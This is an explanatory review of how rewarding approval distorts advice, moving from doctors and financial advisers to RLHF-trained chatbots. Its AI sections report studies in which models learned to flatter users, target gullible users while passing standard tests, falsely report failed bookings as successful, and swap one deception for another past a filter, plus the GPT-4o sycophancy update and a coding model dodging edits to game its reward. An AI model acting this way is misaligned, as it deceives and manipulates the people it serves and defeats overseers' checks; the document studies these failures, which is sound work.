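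Fenton's team returned to the question in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), which studied 92,952 people. They found no link between satisfaction and death until they adjusted for how healthy people said they were. After that adjustment, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying within the two-year survey, but the link held only for women. Catering to patients does not obviously explain that difference between the sexes. Perhaps cheerful people rate both their doctors and their own health highly. Among people who report the same health, the cheerful ones would then be sicker than their ratings suggest.

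Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings*, avoided the problem of sicker patients by measuring treatment and satisfaction in different people. For each of 100,743 primary care practitioners, they used one sample of patients to estimate how much low-value care the practitioner's patients received, such as prostate tests for men over 75, and a separate sample to measure how patients rated their care. Ratings were almost the same whether a practitioner's patients received a lot of low-value care or a little. The exception was waiting times, which patients rated worse where there was more low-value care. No other rating differed by more than 0.058 points on a ten-point scale.

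This is good evidence that doctors don't generally earn better ratings by doing more. It doesn't contradict the antibiotic studies, because ordering an unnecessary test is catering only if the patient wanted it. Patients probably don't ask for most of these tests, and other doctors ordered many of them. The claim that satisfying patients kills them is not well supported, and *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* concludes that better reported experiences often go with safer hospitals and better results. Approval becomes a bad guide mainly when patients want something that won't help them.

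### Financial advisers and their clients' mistakes

Many investors also want things that won't help them. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar trained auditors to pose as clients who wanted help with their retirement savings. The auditors made 284 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area between April and August 2008, presenting one of four portfolios at each visit.

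Some had put 30% of their money into a single industry that had done well the year before, and asked for more investments of that kind. This is called chasing returns and is usually a mistake. Others held 30% in their employer's shares, which is risky because they could lose their job and their savings together. A third group already held a sensible mix of bonds and index funds, which follow the whole market for a low fee. The rest had only cash and no particular views.

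Advisers paid by commission earn more when clients trade often and buy actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments for a higher fee and on average do worse. So these advisers had a financial reason to encourage return-chasing and to break up the other portfolios. The table below, from the 2010 draft of *The Market for Financial Advice*, shows how advisers treated each portfolio relative to the return-chasing one, in percentage points, after adjusting for the client's age and income and the month of the visit.

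| Client's portfolio | Visits | Encouraged more of the same | Discouraged it | Reacted positively at first | Recommended active funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return-chasing | 103 | baseline | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| Employer's shares | 62 | −17 | no clear difference | no clear difference | −20 |
| Index funds | 49 | −28 | +40 | +20 | +26 (borderline) |
| Cash | 70 | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | +32 |

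Advisers were most critical of the best portfolio, the one already invested in index funds. They recommended active funds in 142 of the 284 visits and index funds in only 21. Switching from index funds to active funds would cost a client about one percentage point a year in fees, or roughly 24% of the final sum over 30 years. Advisers who mentioned fees tended to play them down, for instance by saying that a 2% charge was not much above the industry average.

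Advisers' first reaction to the client's existing investments was negative in 82 of the 206 visits across the three invested portfolios and positive in 35. Clients with index funds got a warmer first reaction than return-chasers but then the most discouragement. This would be expected if some advisers complimented clients' past choices before trying to sell them something different, although averages can't show that the same advisers did both. Return-chasers got less encouragement than the study's abstract might suggest, since advisers told clients to put more into their existing strategy in only 27 visits across all three groups.

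Most of this is advisers pushing for their own gain, which the interest rules for brokers are meant to restrain. Catering is easier to see in the portfolio with the employer's shares. Selling the shares would have earned the adviser a commission and reduced the client's risk. Yet advisers were not clearly more likely to discourage this portfolio than the return-chasing one, and they recommended active funds less often. The auditors had spoken warmly of their employers, and Mullainathan and colleagues suggest that advisers feared losing credibility if they criticised a company the client liked. But they also suggest that advisers may have taken these clients to be cautious or passive investors, so the evidence for catering is suggestive at best.

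Financial planners objected instead that the auditors had mostly met salespeople. The draft largely supports this, since most of the advisers worked for banks or retail investment firms and depended on commissions, and very few were independent. The study therefore can't show how a planner with a fiduciary duty would have behaved. It does describe the advice that people with $50,000 or $100,000 were likely to find, and a client may not know the difference between the two kinds of adviser. The auditors, who had some training in finance, said after 200 of the 284 visits that they would return to the same adviser with their own money.

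Canadian records suggest that some advisers give bad advice because they believe in it. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) examined the accounts of about 800,000 clients of more than 10,000 advisers. Clients' characteristics, including age and risk tolerance, explained only 13% of the variation in their portfolios' risk. Where advisers had portfolios at the same firm, the best predictor of a client's risk was how much risk the adviser took personally. If these advisers had been catering to their clients, the clients' portfolios should have differed more from one another.

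### Why agreement makes an advisor look competent

An advisor can have a reason to cater to clients' existing beliefs even if clients dislike flattery and want only the truth. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, 2006) explains why, using an economic model of newspapers that slant the news toward what their readers already believe. The reasoning carries over easily to advice. The numbers in the following example are invented.

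Suppose Joan thinks there is a 70% chance that surgery is the better option for her knee. Half of all advisors are experts who always identify the better option, and the other half are ordinary advisors who get it right 80% of the time. Joan can't tell which kind she has. If both kinds of advisor are honest, she should expect an expert to recommend surgery 70% of the time and an ordinary advisor to recommend it 62% of the time. The 62% includes correct recommendations (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56) and mistaken ones (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06).

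Joan can now use the recommendation to update her estimate of whether the advisor is an expert. If she hears "surgery", the probability rises from 50% to 53%, which is 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.62). If she hears "wait", it falls to 44%, or 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.38). Her inference is reasonable, because someone who contradicts a belief she has reason to hold is somewhat more likely to be mistaken.

Suppose an ordinary advisor's examination suggests that Joan should wait. Given her 70% starting estimate, there is a 63% chance that waiting is better, so the honest recommendation is to wait. But the advisor will look more competent by recommending surgery. If Joan will never learn which option was better, an advisor who cares only about reputation will do better by recommending surgery than by being honest.

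The advisor can't pander every time, because Joan would catch on. If every ordinary advisor always said "surgery", only an expert would ever say "wait". With these numbers, the temptation disappears once ordinary advisors pander in about one in five of the cases where they should say "wait". Joan then gets worse advice, and she can no longer learn anything about an advisor's competence from the recommendation, because ordinary advisors recommend surgery exactly as often as experts do.

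The remedy in the model is feedback. If Joan later finds out which option was better, a wrong recommendation shows her that the advisor is ordinary. In this example, honesty becomes the advisor's better policy once Joan has more than about a 38% chance of finding out. In practice the chance may be much lower, because Joan can't have the operation and also see how the exercises would have gone. A cold clears up with or without an antibiotic, so the patient may credit the drug. Ratings collected minutes after a consultation reflect the advisor's reputation almost entirely, because patients have had little chance to learn which option was better.

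The model leaves out many things, including advisors who care about their clients. In the model, Joan also starts with a sensible belief. An investor who chases returns starts with a worse one, so an advisor who panders to it does more damage.

### Does disclosure help?

Regulators often respond to a conflict of interest by making the advisor disclose it, so that the client can allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisors who had examined the jar closely sent them suggestions. The researchers paid some advisors according to how accurate the participant's estimate was and others according to how high it was. They told some participants that their advisor was paid more for a higher estimate.

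Advisors paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the participant didn't know about their incentive, and about $24 when the participant did. Participants who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than participants who didn't know. The advisors may have exaggerated more after disclosure because they expected participants to discount their advice, or because they felt that misleading someone who had been warned was acceptable.

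Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the client. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had people choose between two lotteries on the advice of someone who gained if they took the worse one. People who were told about this conflict trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it, partly because refusing would now seem to accuse the advisor of bias or deny the advisor a reward. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A few days to think at home might ease the pressure on a financial client in the same way.

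Not every test of disclosure has gone badly. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters gave their result in the title of *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013). In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisors choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and advisors turned it down more often when they would have to disclose it. Disclosure therefore seems most useful when it discourages advisors from taking on a conflict, and least useful when they can't avoid one and the client has to work out how much to discount the advice.

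Disclosing that an advisor wants approval may do little to help the person being advised. Joan already assumes that her surgeon wants her to leave satisfied, so a notice confirming it wouldn't help her tell whether "go ahead" was an honest answer. Rules against pushing don't help either, since a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a boy because he guesses that the father wants it hasn't pushed anyone. The father may well give the visit five stars, and a service that rewards ratings will then reward the doctor, just as a developer who trains a chatbot on ratings would reward it for similar advice. A colleague who explains why the boy doesn't need the drug will probably get five stars too, but may have to spend longer with the father to earn them.

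## How does training on approval teach an AI to steer its users?

A doctor who collects five-star ratings can decide how much to let them influence her. Ratings can affect a chatbot more directly, because developers use them to change the model that writes the answers.

### From a rating to a changed model

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Approval usually becomes part of training after that, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score, called the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones and less likely to write ones like the rest. Developers repeat this over many questions.

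People can't score that many answers, so a second model, the reward model, usually does it. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. From their choices, the model learns to give each answer a number, its reward, that predicts how often people would pick it over another. In the most common version, if raters prefer one answer 60 times out of 100, the two rewards differ by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

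*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how a mild preference like this can become a strong habit. It analyses an idealised form of training that raises the reward while keeping the model fairly close to its starting point. This training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward.

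Suppose, with invented numbers, that before this training a model recommends that people in Joan's position go ahead with surgery 30% of the time and wait 70% of the time. Raters prefer "go ahead" in 60 out of 100 comparisons. After training, the model will recommend surgery 39% of the time if β is 1, 76% if β is 5, and 96% if β is 10. In all three cases, the raters still prefer the cautious answer in 40 out of 100 comparisons.

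The same process can make a model more willing to disagree if raters prefer answers that correct them. If the model almost never says "go ahead" before training, there is little for training to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing answers had scored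 higher and less common on the rest.

These reward models favoured correction more often than not, but the questions had known answers, so raters had a fair chance of noticing a mistake. Someone rating an answer to Joan has much less to check it against.

### Three treatments

An approval reward gives an advisor a different goal from the one Joan would want it to have. Write r for a recommendation and w for its wording. The two goals are then:

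- Serving the user: choose the r with the highest expected value to her, E[V(r)].
- Winning approval: choose the r and the w with the highest chance of approval, P(approval | r, w).

Under the first goal, wording matters only because the user has to understand the advice, but under the second, the advisor can also adjust the wording to get a better score. The following invented example shows how much difference this can make for a user choosing among three treatments.

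| Treatment | Value to the user (out of 100) | Chance of approval, plain wording | Chance of approval, most effective wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| B | 55 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| C | 40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

An advisor that serves the user recommends A. An advisor that seeks her approval but uses plain wording recommends B, the option she is most likely to approve, and the user loses 15 points of value. If the approval-seeking advisor also chooses the wording, it recommends C, and the user loses 30 points.

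The third advisor recommends C, which is the worst treatment for the user and the one she was least likely to approve of in plain wording, so it isn't giving her what she wants. It picks C because wording can raise C's approval by 50 percentage points, compared with 15 for A and 5 for B. Wording might affect approval of a treatment this much if the treatment's drawbacks come late or are easy to leave out. An advisor that only caters to the user's existing preferences is limited by what she already likes, but shaping her approval can remove that limit.

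Good wording also raises approval of A from 0.50 to 0.65, so an honest advisor can improve its ratings by explaining A well. But a developer who rewards only approval will still get an advisor that recommends C.

A model can learn to steer users without intending to deceive them. Suppose it answers questions like Joan's thousands of times during training, and its wording varies by chance. Some answers mention stiffness at the start, some at the end, and some not at all. The reward model scores each answer by predicting how much people will approve of it. If answers that play down the stiffness score slightly higher, training makes them more common, and the advisor picks up the habit.

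### Training on simulated thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of how far training on approval can lead a chatbot to steer its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both groups, and repeated the process with the new version.

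The experiments used four settings. In one, users described a temptation, such as gambling or theft, and approved when the chatbot encouraged them. In another, users asked about politics and approved when the chatbot agreed with them. In both, the chatbot learned to cater to them. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy more. The trained chatbot called this "more like a temporary loan" and told her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

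In the third setting, users weren't sure whether to do something risky, such as smoking for the first time. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience and gave better ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks and make users more likely to go ahead. In the fourth, users asked the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool failed and users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of booking.

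These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with Llama's 8 billion.

Not everyone with a gambling problem wants encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues used a mixed population for the temptation setting. Background notes described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent, and only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

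The chatbot learned to identify exploitable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only clue was a favourite colour, red for exploitable users and blue for the others. When the opening messages were identical, the chatbot had to work out the kind of user from the conversation, and often got it wrong. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

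Targeting also made the problem hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change after training, and when 2% of users were exploitable, they showed none. Nothing in those tests suggests that the user is someone the chatbot has learned to exploit.

Williams and colleagues also asked trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. The models almost always presented harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even when they had to misread the user's situation, and rarely stated an openly harmful motive. The training had not used written reasoning, so its effects had spread to reasoning that nobody had rewarded. Something similar may have happened to the paediatricians who diagnosed more bacterial infections when they thought a parent wanted antibiotics.

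This reasoning is weak evidence of what the models were doing internally. The researchers got detailed explanations only by using a prompt they call very extreme, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer.

### Safety measures that partly backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to add standard safety data, with examples of good and bad answers to other questions, to the training material. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the material. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

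The second was to have another AI model read the best-rated conversations and discard any that looked harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking setting it replaced one form of deception with another. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and more often discouraged people from making them. For example, it told a user who wanted film festival tickets that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. This happened even though the researchers had told the filtering model that users couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive. A user will eventually discover that a booking doesn't exist, but may never suspect that the chatbot had a reason to discourage one.

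In the temptation and political settings, the filter removed most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole. If a developer removes one form of manipulation but leaves the incentive in place, another form that is harder to detect may appear.

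### How far can we trust simulated users?

The researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble, and some details are artificial. The booking tool failed every time. Risky actions reliably led to good experiences, whereas in real life a first cigarette or a skipped dose of medicine might not. An AI model, not a person, classified which replies were harmful. Williams and colleagues acknowledge much of this and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would.

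They also argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, because a small minority of real users giving this kind of feedback would be enough. That is a good answer to the objection that most people are not so gullible. But it doesn't settle whether even gullible people would keep rewarding a chatbot that encouraged them to steal, or how many of them the training data would have to include before a model learned to pick them out.

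Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with real users, which would mean exposing vulnerable people to harmful advice. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a later study, used a less extreme task. It trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, rewarding whichever version simulated customers, voters or readers preferred. The study tracked five kinds of harmful content in each model's output, such as misdescribed products and disinformation. Nine of the ten measures rose after training, although both models were instructed to stay truthful. Only disinformation in one model's social media posts became less common.

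Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, misleading sales pitches from one model rose from 0.9% to at most 1.4%. The damage may have been smaller than in the study by Williams and colleagues because El and Zou's simulated audiences picked the message they preferred, while Williams and colleagues had created users who rewarded harm directly. When El and Zou tested one of the trained models on people, participants preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so what a model learns from a simulated audience can work on real people, at least in sales.

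*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on Meta's AI chatbot, Meta AI, whose users can attach hearts to its replies. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but users who gave more hearts were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or so later. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, combined it with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on real users.

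The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without that reward. But its helpfulness score, from a reward model based on expert raters' judgments, fell by 16%. A version with less weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. Safety scores fell for both. Han and colleagues say helpfulness and safety were maintained, which seems generous for the first version.

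The trained models became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have received one. The share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said it turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. This is a crude case of a model learning whatever goes along with approval, apparently without any intention to deceive.

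Both trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original. That could be a serious fault in an advisor, who needs to learn what matters to someone like Joan before recommending anything. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether users got worse advice, but they found that the reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones.

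### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of this kind was an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI describes it in detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version, released on 24 and 25 April, flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday the 27th the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

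OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

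In the three-treatment example, a modest change in the balance between rewards can move the advisor from the best treatment straight to the worst. Suppose a developer scores each answer by averaging its value to the user, divided by 100, with its chance of approval when worded most effectively. With equal weights, A scores highest, at 0.675, against 0.65 for both B and C. If approval gets 60% of the weight, C scores highest, at 0.70, against 0.67 for A and B.

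OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and didn't mention sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

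The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up will probably do well in a test that counts them, even if its advice is bad. An online medical service would have the same problem if it paid doctors according to patient ratings and then used those ratings to judge whether the pay scheme was improving care.

This episode doesn't prove that thumbs-up data caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not described retraining the model without the thumbs signal. Its two statements also differ slightly about the ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, says that OpenAI ordinarily uses thumbs ratings to teach its models and that this time it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The later account describes the ratings as an additional reward signal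 in this update. Perhaps OpenAI had used them before in a different way.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings, and said they are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide, but Joan may still never learn how the exercises would have gone.

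### What laboratories said in 2026

Developers still train models on feedback from users. In March 2026 the software company Cursor described doing this with its programming model, Composer. According to Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer*, part of the reward came from the edits that the model made to users' code. Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it would not be penalised for code it hadn't written. Without a change to the reward, it would have made fewer and fewer edits, so Cursor changed it after noticing the trend.

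Rewards led Meta's chatbot to ask fewer questions and Cursor's Composer to ask more, in both cases for reasons that had little to do with whether the user needed to be asked. A counsellor who answers every hard question with another question may be avoiding blame, much as Composer did.

OpenAI makes a broader commitment in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains its published rules for model behaviour. The company intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. This resembles the interest rules for financial advisers. It excludes some bad reasons for wanting approval, but a developer could still use approval to measure benefit.

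### Would it be enough to drop the thumbs-up?

Ratings from users may be riskier than ratings from paid raters. Users judge answers to their own questions, and someone with a mistaken belief will tend to approve of an answer that matches it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on user ratings produces more sycophancy than training on independent raters' judgments, though they have not tested this. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer. It can learn what pleases raters in general, but it can't tailor an answer to one rater's weaknesses as it can with a user whose history it has in memory.

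But some sycophancy doesn't come from approval ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to compare 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Adding a claim such as "I think the answer is B" to a question shifted the models' answers toward B, even before any training on good answers or preferences. The shift was larger when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger known to be unreliable. The models had apparently learned this from ordinary text, where it often makes sense to believe people who know the subject.

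The tendency to give in to objections had a different origin. When a model had answered correctly and the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models trained only to predict text mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training gave in more often. In the OLMo-2 family, the tendency grew at each later stage, while in Tülu-3 it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and training on preferences then reduced it.

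Yao and colleagues tested fairly small models and looked only at which letter each one chose, so the results may not hold for long conversations about personal decisions. But they suggest a developer could stop training on thumbs-ups and still have a model that gives in when Joan objects. One possible source of this habit is the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI says existing models write some of its examples, and a model that has learned to please its raters could pass the habit on through its answers.

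## Do today's AI advisors tell users what they want to hear, and do users follow them?

Training on approval can make a chatbot flatter its users, but developers also train against flattery, so only tests of the finished models can show how they behave. In these tests, models take the user's side more often than people do. The effect on users' decisions is less clear, and some of the best studies have conflicting results.

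### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues, whose experiment showed that people prefer a chatbot that endorses their behaviour in a conflict, also measured how often commercial models endorse users' behaviour without special instructions. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, and used another AI model to judge whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

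On 3,027 general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it much more often. Another 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had decided against every poster, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

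Cheng and colleagues report that, overall, models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. The figure appears to be in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. On that reading, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests.

These percentages count only answers that took an explicit side. A typical model did so for 885 of the 3,027 general requests, so most people making such requests would have received neither explicit approval nor disapproval. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral answer as approval.

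Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object to the comparison with Reddit because people expect to argue there, so any polite advisor might look sycophantic next to a Reddit user. Cheng and colleagues report that their results held up when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead, which partly answers the objection. Maier and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, in which people discussed a donation to charity in a live chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant who had similar instructions. The AI affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, and the human advisors did so in 47%. Human advisors openly challenged the person in 3% of conversations, and the AI never did. The gap between AI and people therefore seems real, although people also often agree with each other.

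A good way to test whether an AI advisor tells users what they want to hear is to keep the question the same and reverse the user's wishes. This is better than measuring how often the advisor agrees, because a model with lenient standards would endorse most people even if their wishes had no effect on its answers. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran this test on 30 decisions, ranging from estimating a tax bill to sharing money with a stranger. They wrote two opening messages for each decision, from users leaning in opposite directions, and counted the arguments in the replies. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 gave more arguments for the user's side than against it in 24 of the 30 decisions, and fewer in only two.

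They sent the same messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the ones behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones on average. The slant hasn't grown since 2024, and nearly three quarters of the models were less slanted than the two in the experiment. Some of the slant may be legitimate, because a user's leaning can be evidence of what the user values.

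Maier and colleagues found something similar in their model's recommendations. Their participants were deciding how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. When the researchers gave the model this decision, it donated all £97 in all 20 attempts. When it advised participants, it suggested an average of about £37, almost the same as the human advisors' £36. Maier and colleagues think the model was accommodating the user's point of view. That could be catering or reasonable respect for how people want to spend their own money.

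### Agreement and direction in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude for ones that might lead users to hold false beliefs, hand their value judgments over to the AI, or act against their own values. To protect users' privacy, they had an automated tool rate the conversations and summarise the patterns. They cite Carl Rogers for the idea that people have to discover their values for themselves, so their standard has the same origin as non-directiveness in genetic counselling.

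The ratings covered both sycophantic agreement and directive guidance. In some conversations, Claude endorsed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said what to do about the relationship. Some users asked Claude to write every message they sent to a romantic interest, and it supplied the exact words and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying.

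A genetic counsellor would call such a script directive, but these users had asked to be told what to do and kept coming back for the next instruction. Directive advice can therefore also cater to people who want someone else to decide.

Serious cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, although rates were higher in conversations about relationships and health. These low rates are compatible with the high rates of agreement that Cheng and colleagues found, because that study counted even mild endorsements and tested only requests that invited them, whereas most people who talk to Claude aren't asking for personal advice.

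Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Such conversations became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, so the trend may not hold for all users.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or does next. But they found some users who had sent messages Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

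### What agreement does to people's decisions

In two experiments with 1,605 participants in total, Cheng and colleagues asked people to imagine being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Compared with those who read criticism, those who read endorsement rated themselves 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other. They were also 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

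These effects were larger than those in the live chats about people's own conflicts, where the figures were 25% and 10%. People probably have firmer opinions about their own quarrels than about ones they have just read about.

Replies in a warm, human tone were no more influential than neutral ones. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but its endorsement influenced them just as much as when they thought it came from a person. Labeling advice as AI-generated would therefore probably not protect users.

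These experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show whether the endorsement or the criticism moved people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot that described several perspectives without taking a side. In one experiment, 1,099 people considered a conflict, and the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than the neutral one did. This suggests that criticism may account for part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found, although they measured slightly different outcomes.

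In their main study, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Every other day, participants discussed personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. A control group used no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and intended more strongly to act on the advice. They were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral chatbot.

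By the end of the study, people given the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did but enjoyed it slightly less, rating their satisfaction 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. All of these outcomes are self-reported. The researchers had instructed the sycophantic chatbot to agree, so the study shows the effects of steady agreement but doesn't measure how much ordinary chatbots agree with their users.

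Conlon and Schwardmann studied choices instead of feelings, and their results surprised most experts. Each of their 1,510 American participants made ten of 30 decisions, most of which affected how much money they or someone else received. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking with a chatbot for about three minutes. One version of the chatbot imitated ordinary consumer chatbots, and another was instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning.

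The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between the two sides when people decided alone. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the two sides to move further apart, as they should if a chatbot's agreement pushes people further the way they already lean. The chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer.

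The likely explanation is that a slanted advisor can still be informative. About 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, but some of the other 38% were probably new to the user. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that experienced users expect a chatbot to be agreeable and allow for it. In line with this, people who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leaning than others.

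Additional agreement still cancelled the benefit. When the chatbot had instructions to be more supportive, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77%, the convergence disappeared, and people chose much as they would have without any advice.

Convergence is also not always an improvement. It makes sense when people are estimating a tax bill, but people with different values should often make different choices. If Joan minds stiffness more than pain and another patient minds pain more, good advice about their knees might move their choices further apart. Participants became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, even on questions without a right answer. But being confident in a choice is more like approving of it than benefiting from it, so their confidence can't show that the choices fitted their values better.

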